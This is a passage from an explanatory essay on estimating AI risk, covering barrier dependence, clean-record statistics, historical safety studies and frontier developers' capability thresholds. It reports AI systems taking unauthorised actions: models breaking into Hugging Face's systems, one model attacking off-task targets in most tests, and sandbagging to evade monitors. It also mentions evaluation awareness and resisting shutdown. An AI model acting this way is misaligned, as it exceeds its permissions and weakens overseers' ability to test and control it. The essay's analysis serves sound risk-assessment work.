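P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(capability misused | exists) × P(harm occurs | misused)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that next year's AI models can carry out a complete ransomware attack. If they can, there is a 2% chance that someone uses one against a particular company. The attack must get past two barriers, the developer's misuse monitor and the company's intrusion detector, and each misses 10% of attacks. If they fail independently, 1% of attacks get past both. The overall probability of an undetected AI attack on the company is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

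Now suppose that both barriers recognise attacks by comparing them with the same catalogue of known techniques. In 5% of attacks, the technique is missing from the catalogue and both barriers fail together. This shared cause accounts for half of each barrier's failures. In the remaining 95% of attacks, each barrier fails independently about 5.3% of the time, which keeps its overall failure rate at 10%. The chance that both fail is now:

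0.05 + (0.95 × 0.053²) ≈ 0.053

The overall probability rises to about 1 in 1,900, roughly five times higher. Testing the barriers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each still misses 10% of attacks. A third barrier using the same catalogue would barely help, because almost all the remaining risk comes from techniques missing from the catalogue.

A Bayesian network can represent this kind of dependence. It is a diagram with arrows from each event to the events it influences, plus the probabilities for each combination. In the example, arrows would run from "technique missing from catalogue" to both barriers. An analyst can also use the network to update the estimate. Suppose the analyst thinks independence and the shared cause are equally likely, then stages one attack that gets past both barriers. That result is about five times more likely if the cause is shared, so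 the analyst's belief in the shared cause should rise from 50% to about 84%.

In SaferAI's ransomware network, the AI model's benchmark score influences many of the other quantities. The overall chance that an attack succeeds is the product of its steps, each estimated given the previous step and the benchmark score *B*:

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B)

When a new AI model appears, the analyst can enter its score and recalculate the risk. But the network leaves out some links. For instance, it doesn't directly connect the chance of success to the number of attackers, although easier attacks should attract more criminals.

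It also omits the "leak" term that modellers normally add to an OR gate to cover routes missing from the diagram, much like Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Murray and colleagues leave it out for simplicity, while acknowledging that they haven't found every route. The totals therefore cover only the attacks in the diagram.

### What the nine cyber models found

For the nine-scenario study, SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The small-company ransomware model required 50 estimates from each expert, with a range and a reason for every estimate. This was so much work that the human experts covered only that scenario. For the other eight, SaferAI asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity specialists.

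The ransomware scenario allowed a direct comparison between the human and AI estimates. The AI estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied through the risk model, so the estimated increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times larger with the human experts' figures than with the AI's. The AI estimator also sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI model that could solve a harder task, even though it had been told that such a model could solve all the easier ones too.

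The human answers also had problems. One expert gave the same estimate at every level of AI ability. Another gave a figure one-third of the starting value for attacks without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that value.

Estimated risk was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for amateur phishing, and the AI estimator's explanation was that models help attackers write personalised emails and research their targets. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical model that could solve every task in the two benchmarks used. No single factor, such as the number of attackers or their chance of success, drove the increase across all nine scenarios.

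In the two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Some of this reduction came from the AI estimator's prediction that current tools would mislead or slow down skilled attackers. But at least part of it is a product of the method, because the estimator also gave narrower ranges than the original data supported, which cut off the high values and lowered the average.

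The models also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that companies adopt no new defences, which makes the risk look higher. They omit entirely new kinds of attack and handle extreme losses poorly, which makes it look lower. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures and suggest using the estimates as a guide to which risks deserve attention first.

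### False precision

A figure such as 1 in 1,900 can look like a measurement when it comes from a chain of judgements. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially precise-looking ones. Wisakanto and colleagues respond by placing likelihood and severity in bands that span orders of magnitude. The bands reflect the uncertainty better but lose detail. If one band ran from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, both answers in the two-barrier example would fall inside it, and the analyst might not notice the benefit of separating the barriers.

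SaferAI defends using numbers because other people can see where they came from and challenge them. A claim like "AI will significantly increase ransomware damage" is hard to disprove, because almost any result could fit it. A published range shows how unsure the experts are, and a published list of steps lets a critic object to one estimate without rejecting the whole model. For example, when the experts split over hacking puzzles, their numbers showed how far apart they were, and their written reasons showed why.

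SaferAI tested whether a reviewer would notice bad estimates. It gave a cybersecurity expert 12 probabilities to review, three of which it had falsified along with their supporting reasons, and the expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and planted errors may be easier to notice than honest mistakes.

A stronger test would compare the models' predictions with actual losses. The method paper acknowledges that there is too little data on harm from AI to do this properly. It suggests that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly figures show no effect, the modellers should review their estimates and the factors they included. They would still have to work out why the prediction failed. Attackers might have found the AI less useful than the experts expected, or companies might have improved their defences in ways the model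 left out.

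## How far can a risk estimate be trusted when the accident has never happened?

SaferAI had too few real losses to check its cyber estimates against. For the worst accidents there are none, and the only evidence is a clean record, such as test runs or years of operation without a disaster. Statisticians can work out how much they can conclude from a clean record, and it is usually less than people expect.

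### What a clean record proves

Suppose the company in the invented example runs its AI agent 1,000 times in the closed test environment, and the agent never gets out. If the true chance of an escape is *p* per run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. A statistician asks how large *p* could be before such a record became surprising, and by convention a result is surprising if it had only a 5% chance of occurring:

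(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After 1,000 runs without an escape, the rule of three lets the company say with 95% confidence that the escape rate is below 3 in 1,000. If customers then run the agent 10,000 times a day, that record is still compatible with almost 30 escapes a day. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million such runs. If each run lasted an hour and the company ran 1,000 copies at once, that would take 125 days.

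Software engineers reached this limit decades ago. The most quoted requirement for airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that this is less extreme than it sounds, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. But the requirement excludes software faults, and they argue that nobody could show in advance that complex software meets it.

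Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce that to 114 years.

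Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an experiment in which researchers had removed bugs from six programs one at a time. Removing the first six bugs from one program cut its failure rate from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required reliability, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because bugs that cause frequent failures appear early, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

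Engineers can also draw on what they know about the design, but Littlewood and Strigini show how strong that knowledge would have to be. Someone with no prior view of a program who sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing should expect a 50% chance that it will fail in the next 1,000. To conclude from the same test that the program will probably run for a million hours without failing, they would essentially have to believe it before the test.

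One solution is to design systems that don't need such reliable software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that don't allow anyone to assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Designers of a plant that needs a lower risk must add separate safety mechanisms.

### When the trials are not representative

The rule of three assumes that the trials are a fair sample of future use and that the failure rate stays the same. Frontier AI often violates both assumptions.

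A change in use can raise the failure rate without any change to the model. Suppose an agent fails in 10% of tasks that involve an old type of database, and such tasks make up 1 in 100,000 of the company's tests. The failure rate in testing is 1 in a million, so even 10,000 test runs will almost certainly show no failures. If the company then sells the agent to banks, where 1 in 100 tasks involves such a database, it will fail in 1 in 1,000 tasks. Littlewood and Strigini observed that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict the difference.

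Littlewood and Strigini argue that even after a small repair to ordinary software, engineers can't assume the program is as reliable as before, because the repair may have introduced a worse fault. The engineers regain confidence only by running the repaired program for a long time. Retraining an AI model can change its behaviour much more broadly than a small software repair, so a developer can't simply add together the failure-free runs of successive models.

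The developer could instead treat each release as one trial. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that, for someone with no prior view, the chance that the next product will succeed after *n* successes in a row is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After 20 safe releases, the next one would have a 21/22 chance of being safe and a 4.5% chance of being unsafe. The 4.5% reflects how little 20 trials can prove rather than any measured danger. They still consider the formula optimistic because the new product may differ from the old ones in an important way. Engineers in other industries reduce this problem by changing a trusted design only a little at a time.

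### When a few losses dominate

A record of small incidents can also mislead analysts about how bad the average incident is. A distribution of losses has a heavy tail if very large losses are rare but make up much of the total. The table shows an invented distribution for AI incidents.

| Loss per incident | Share of incidents | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 80% | $800 |
| $10,000 | 16% | $1,600 |
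| $100,000 | 3.2% | $3,200 |
| $1 million | 0.64% | $6,400 |
| $10 million | 0.128% | $12,800 |
| $100 million | 0.032% | $32,000 |

The true average loss is $56,800. An analyst with records of 100 incidents has a 45% chance of seeing no loss above $100,000. In that case, the records might typically show 80 losses of $1,000, 16 of $10,000 and four of $100,000, which average $6,400, about a ninth of the true figure. More than half of the true average comes from losses that occur about once in 3,000 incidents, so another 100 records would probably not include one.

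Nobody has enough data to say whether losses from AI follow this pattern. Touzet and colleagues expect heavy tails and cite them as one reason to keep revising risk models. One plausible cause is that millions of people can use the same model, so a single flaw could affect many of them at once.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

When there is no useful record, an estimate depends on an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. As Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out, analysts who put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion have really estimated it on the assumption that their own reasoning is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

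P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose analysts estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that in that case the risk is 1 in 1,000. The total is:

(0.000001 × 0.99) + (0.001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.000011

This is about 11 in a million. About ten of those eleven come from the possibility of a flaw, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

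A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher.

Some flaws are slips in calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. In other cases the theory is sound but the analysts' model leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium. The theory can also be incomplete. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew that radioactive decay heats it. An AI risk model that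 left out a route to harm would have the same kind of flaw as the Castle Bravo prediction.

In the mid-1960s, a contractor for the US Atomic Energy Commission estimated the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident at between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million billion per year. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) notes that, at the lower probability, a reactor would run for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The commission recognised that the estimates were far too optimistic and attributed much of the error to the difficulty of allowing for shared causes of failure.

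Correcting for a possible flaw matters for claims that a disaster is very unlikely, because an estimate of one in a million leaves almost no room for the true figure to be lower and a lot of room for it to be higher. Ord and colleagues accept that a flaw in an ordinary estimate could make the risk lower than estimated as easily as higher, so the correction matters much less for moderate estimates, such as those SaferAI's experts gave for the malware step.

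A harder problem is that nobody knows what value to give P(X | not A), the risk if the argument fails. In the example above, lowering it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would reduce the total risk to about 1.1 in a million, while raising it to 1 in 10 would increase the total to about 1,000 in a million. Littlewood and Strigini describe the cautious alternative of assuming that the system fails whenever one of the assumptions is wrong. This gives an upper limit of about 1% in the example, but a decision-maker who always used the upper limit would approve very little.

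One objection to the formula is that it would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do so, and that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to cause a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that a similar objection about AI hardly applies, because people claim probabilities of AI disaster that are far from tiny. Those probabilities also come from arguments that could be wrong, so the strength of this reply depends on the strength of those arguments.

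A second argument can reduce the risk of error if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. When critics worried that the Large Hadron Collider might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, physicists gave three reasons why it wouldn't. Tiny black holes should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should be unable to lose their electric charge, and charged ones created by cosmic rays would already have proved harmless. If both claims were wrong, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

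Even so, the chance that all three fail must be far larger than the less than 1 in 10⁴⁰ that one of the physicists mentioned in a talk, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Arguments, like barriers, can also share a weakness. For example, an AI developer's laboratory tests and expert estimates might rely on the same list of scenarios.

### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

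In October 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published its *Reactor Safety Study*, whose incomplete list of accidents Kaplan and Garrick later defended. More than 50 people had spent over three years tracing accident sequences, using fault trees based on two reactors. According to Bartel, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind in poker twice. Unlike poker odds, which can be calculated exactly, the reactor figures depended on sparse data and judgement.

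The NRC later asked a panel of seven experts, chaired by the physicist Hal Lewis, to review the study. In 1978 the panel praised the study's methods but found that it understated its uncertainties and claimed too much in its summary. The study assumed unrealistically good evacuations, did not deal properly with fires, earthquakes and human error, and considered only reactors running at full power. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and warned against using the absolute risk figures uncritically.

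Two months later, on 28 March, pumps in a cooling system failed at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps didn't work either. Pressure opened a relief valve, which then stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. The leak continued for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. The public received no significant dose of radiation.

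The study had given useful warning of this kind of accident, and the main problem was that regulators had not acted on it. It found that small leaks of coolant were more important than people had thought, and large pipe breaks less so. The Lewis panel had also pointed to weak research behind the regulations on small leaks, human errors and unexpected changes in a reactor's operating conditions. The President's Commission on the accident found that the NRC had nevertheless concentrated on large breaks in licensing reactors. GAO's *Three Mile Island*, in which the US Congress's audit office reviewed eight investigations, concluded that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies behind the accident for some time but had not considered most of them important.

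The accident is a much weaker test of the study's probabilities. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* (WASH-1400 is the study's report number) found the accident consistent with the estimated probability of such a release of radioactivity. But American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years (the operating years of all reactors added together), and one accident in that time is compatible with any rate from about 1 in 16,000 to about 1 in 70 per reactor-year. Very different estimates would therefore also have been consistent with the accident.

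Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis panel and later directed the NRC's research, said in a 2015 lecture that the study had missed no important accident sequence and that its frequencies were "more or less right". His opinion carries weight because his own panel had severely criticised the study, but it is not a statistical test. The American Nuclear Society's history, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, describes the study as prophetic. That judgement is easier to make in hindsight, because the study also described many accidents that did not happen. The case supports using a risk model to decide which scenarios need attention first, but gives much less support for relying on its estimate of total risk.

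### The Space Shuttle

Bartel recounts that NASA tried fault trees in the 1960s but backed away from them because the resulting numbers were so uncertain. The Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, on the programme's 25th flight. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for more than 270 years and expected to lose only one.

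The flights before *Challenger* could not settle the disagreement. By the rule of three, 24 safe flights show only that the risk was below about 1 in 8. If the engineers were right, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 flights would be safe.

The argument-failure formula would have been more useful. Suppose that in 1985 someone thought the managers were 90% likely to be right and the engineers 10%. The combined risk would have been about 1 in 1,000 per flight, a hundred times the managers' figure.

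NASA lost a second Shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003, and retired the fleet in 2011 after 135 flights. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of at least two losses would have been 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been less than one in a million. The engineers' estimate was clearly much better, but two losses are compatible with any constant rate from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. NASA also changed both the Shuttle and its procedures after *Challenger*, so the flights were not identical trials.

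*Big Bang, Low Bar* compares this case with AI and points out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either. It argues that when a decision can't wait, people have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities. The Shuttle shows that such an estimate can still be worth having. The engineers based their rough figure on close knowledge of the hardware, whereas the flight record was too short to support the managers' reassuring one.

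### Accidents that leave no investigators

People remember the Shuttle estimates and the *Reactor Safety Study* partly because accidents followed. Low estimates that turn out to be right attract less attention, so we can't tell from famous cases how often experts are overconfident. If an accident killed everyone who could investigate it, nobody would be left to add the failed estimate to the record.

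Suppose the yearly chance of some disaster is either 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. If the disaster would leave witnesses, 50 years without a disaster are strong evidence for the lower figure, since at 1 in 10 the chance of such a run is only about 0.5%. If it would leave no witnesses, anyone alive to check after 50 years will find a clean record whichever figure is true. The rule of three assumes that a failure would have appeared in the record, so it doesn't apply to disasters that leave no witnesses.

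Ord and colleagues describe how this problem affected the safety case for an earlier particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State. Some people feared it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole planet into more of the same matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the visible stars. In 2005, five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival was not enough to show safety, because people could only ever observe that their own planet had survived.

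They looked instead for evidence that would differ if the risk were high. If such disasters often destroyed planets, most surviving observers would live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. Because the Earth formed relatively late, they calculated that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues note that this figure depends on a complex model of when planets formed and on a particular way of reasoning from the existence of observers, either of which could be wrong.

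Cosmic rays were producing collisions like those in particle accelerators long before anyone built one, but frontier AI has no such natural counterpart. Years without an AI catastrophe that kills everyone would not by themselves show that the risk is low. The evidence would have to come from smaller accidents, tests, and knowledge of how such a catastrophe could happen.

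## How do capability thresholds deal with what is not known?

The absence of an AI catastrophe so far is weak evidence about the chance of one, and experts' estimates of that chance vary widely. Most frontier AI developers therefore base their decisions on what a model can do, which they can test. They name a dangerous ability, set a capability threshold for it, and test each new model to see whether it requires stronger safeguards or a halt.

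### Turning a harm into a test

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The company traces a route by which an AI model could lead to such harm, identifies the ability that route depends on, and describes two levels of that ability. A model at the High level makes an existing danger significantly worse, while one at the Critical level creates a kind of danger with no ready precedent.

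| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a general goal |
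| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled engineering assistant | Fully automates AI research |
| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model during development and add safeguards before release | Have safeguards during development too, and halt until it has specified them |

These definitions replace the open question of whether a model will lead to disaster with a narrower one that testers can work on before release. OpenAI tracks an ability this closely only if it can identify a causal route to severe harm and find tests that closely follow the danger. The harm must also be new compared with what people could do using the tools of about 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to repair. Under these criteria, dangers that nobody has thought of or knows how to measure get no threshold.

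OpenAI also studies some abilities that do not yet qualify, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, and it handles some risks without relying on a threshold. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. For harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections, the newer document calls the company's methods exploratory and favours monitoring after release over testing before release.

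The two documents also show that a level of ability is only loosely connected to an amount of harm. The newer document covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the older document's definition of severe harm. Yet the newer document's top tier for cyberattacks is worded almost exactly like the older one's Critical level.

Anthropic uses similar levels in version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026. CB-1 covers significant help with known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. They correspond roughly to OpenAI's High and Critical levels for biology, but reaching one does not by itself commit Anthropic to stop, because the policy separates the safeguards the company will adopt on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability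 Levels. It also sets alert thresholds for its tests, so that a result can prompt action before a model reaches one of these levels.

These texts change quickly. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching levels that were only hypothetical when most of the text was written in 2023. No new version had appeared by early October. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, describes the company as still working on a framework for its newer training practices. OpenAI therefore used the April 2025 definitions for its decisions that summer.

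### Ruling a level out and ruling it in

If a developer wants to know whether a model can break into well-protected systems through flaws that nobody has found, it could first test the model on an easier task, such as writing an attack for a flaw that is already public. A model that fails this task, even with good tools and many attempts, will almost certainly fail the harder one too, so the developer can conclude that it is below the threshold. But a model that succeeds might be barely able to do the easier task or capable of much more. OpenAI acknowledges that passing some of its tests does not establish that a model has reached a threshold.

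To rule a level in, the developer must demonstrate something close to the dangerous ability itself. That takes more time and usually requires experts to set realistic targets and check what the model did.

Ruling out a capability level also depends on how hard the testers try. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will usually look incapable if it is tested once, but it has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, reports that OpenAI's newest model succeeded in 59% of attempts on average across ten long attack scenarios, but completed nine of the ten at least once. This matters because a real attacker may need only one success.

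*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists full elicitation among the features that developers' policies share. Full elicitation means testing a model in a way that does not underestimate what it can do. OpenAI also treats any one-time test as a lower bound on a model's capabilities and adds a safety margin. The size of the margin is a matter of judgement, because it has to cover techniques that nobody has invented yet.

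A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, although the evidence came largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. Sandbagging casts much more doubt on a finding that a model is below a capability level than on a finding that it has reached one, since a model cannot produce a working attack by pretending to be less able. OpenAI's rules call for either a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or a cautious upper estimate of the model's true capability.

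When a developer cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it can treat the model as if it has. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse for biological weapons without having established that the model needed them. The reasoning is that unnecessary safeguards cost money and block some legitimate work, but missing safeguards could contribute to a disaster. However, if a developer's tests become too easy, it will be unable to rule out the threshold for any new model. The classification will then no longer distinguish the models that most need protection, and only harder tests can fix this.

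### OpenAI's cyber decisions in 2026

OpenAI used precautionary classification twice for cybersecurity in 2026. In February it treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, as High without firm proof that the model had reached that level. It also placed a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. Then, in early August, it tested Astra.

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for its model Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) emphasized that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical. OpenAI nevertheless acted at once, moving Astra into more isolated test environments, restricting the model's network and tool access, encrypting its files, and pausing any internal work with Astra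 that did not meet the new security rules.

Some of the measures were also a response to the July 2026 incident, in which other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. Staff were expected to pause activity after an alert about a likely serious breach unless they could show within 30 minutes that it was false. A finding of "cannot rule out" therefore led to substantial delay and extra computing before anyone had established what Astra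 could do.

The firmer finding came on 1 September, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company reached it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks that involve writing attacks for known flaws. A perfect score could not show how far Astra's ability exceeded what the test measures, and OpenAI also worried that some of the material had been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new version from 20 serious browser-component flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

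Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, which have extra protection against attack. In the browser, it combined several previously unknown flaws so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user account to full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

Irregular's results are harder to reconcile with that conclusion. Astra solved 86 of 226 tasks involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 39% of the tasks that Irregular had rated hard, up from 17%, but neither model solved any in the top group, "Elite". Irregular judged that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets.

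Both sets of results can be right, because a failure in one set of tests does not disprove a success in another, especially if tests give only a lower bound on capability. The targets also differed. Astra broke into a browser component in Irregular's tests too, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, which normally contains such an attack. That success therefore did not show that Astra could defeat a fully protected browser. But the Critical definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's public summary describes one browser and one operating system in detail. Assessors must still judge how many systems count as "many" and how much protection makes one "hardened". OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as Critical was cautious, but another careful assessor could have concluded only that they "cannot rule out" Critical capability.

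The commitment to halt also leaves room for interpretation. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, before Astra had a formal classification, OpenAI stopped some work on the model and continued the rest under stricter controls. When it announced that Astra was Critical, it had already concluded that the new safeguards were sufficient. It released the model two days later, with access to the most advanced hacking abilities restricted. An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. The company therefore decides both whether a model has reached the Critical threshold and when work on it can continue.

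### From ability to real-world effect

Even if everyone agreed that Astra was Critical, they would not know how likely it was to contribute to a disaster. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a model's abilities are an imperfect proxy for risk. Risk also depends on how many malicious people want to use the model, how skilled they are, and how well society has prepared. A threshold that ignores these factors may be too lax, or it may be too strict because harm can be unlikely even when a model is able to cause it.

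The most direct evidence of the gap comes from biology. AI models score well on written tests of laboratory knowledge, which suggests they could help beginners do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested this in a real laboratory with 153 novices, randomly assigned to work either with AI models or with only the internet. They attempted five tasks that together represent the steps needed to make a virus from genetic material.

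The AI made no clear difference to how many people completed the workflow. In the AI group 5.2% succeeded, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, or about four people against five. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 68.8% of them grew cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

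These results are a good reason not to treat a high test score as proof of a large effect. Practical work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, and written questions test neither very well. But the trial is much weaker evidence that AI gives no help. So few people finished the whole workflow that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. It also used models from mid-2025, so it cannot show how much help a 2026 model would give.

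The trial took place in the summer of 2025, when OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards because its models were approaching the High level for biology. Hong and colleagues' findings do not show that OpenAI was wrong to do so, because a developer has to decide before such a trial is finished, and the upper end of their range would be a serious increase in danger. A trial like this could still help the developer adjust its thresholds later, especially if it tested the newest models and enough people completed the work.

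### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A capability threshold is also a poor guide to how a model will behave when nobody has asked it to do harm. OpenAI distinguishes between severe cyber harm that a malicious person could cause by using Astra and harm that Astra could cause by taking unauthorised actions of its own. The risk of unauthorised actions depends on what the model tends to do as well as on what it can do.

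OpenAI compared the two models' tendencies in a test based on the July incident. It gave them the hardest tasks from the cyber evaluation where the incident happened, and added tempting targets in the surrounding security systems that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra did not try in any.

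If those results carry over to real use, Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to attack something without permission, despite its higher capability level. A developer that looked only at the levels would apply stricter rules to Astra and might miss GPT-5.6 Sol's worse behaviour. Capability still matters, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. In the invented test from the first section, an agent that often tries to leave its environment but fails may cause less harm than one that tries once and succeeds.

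A score of zero also does not prove that Astra would never attempt this. By the rule of three, a hundred tests with no attempts would still be consistent with a rate of up to 3%, and that limit applies only if the tests are a fair sample of real use, which they may not be. Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI amended its safety report, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), to clarify that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. It gave evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as one reason for caution. In a separate simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, so problems had become rarer but had not disappeared.

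Adding a threshold for dangerous tendencies would be difficult. Testers can show that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed once, but a tendency is a rate that can change with the task, the instructions and the tools. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down, still consist mainly of abilities, such as evading monitors or working alone for long periods, and the company calls most of these tiers exploratory. In practice, reaching High or Critical capability in any tracked area triggers a requirement for a report on safeguards against misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what the model's developers intended. The developer then has to argue that the model will be safe enough in the conditions where it will run, which is the purpose of a safety case.

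### Using risk to set the level

Koessler and colleagues propose tying capability thresholds more closely to harm by basing them on risk thresholds, which are limits on the likelihood and severity of harm that people are willing to accept. British nuclear regulators, for instance, consider it unacceptable for a plant to pose a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 to a member of the public, and consider a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. An AI developer or regulator would first choose a limit like this. It would then build a risk model and set the capability threshold at the highest level of capability that keeps the estimated risk within the limit.

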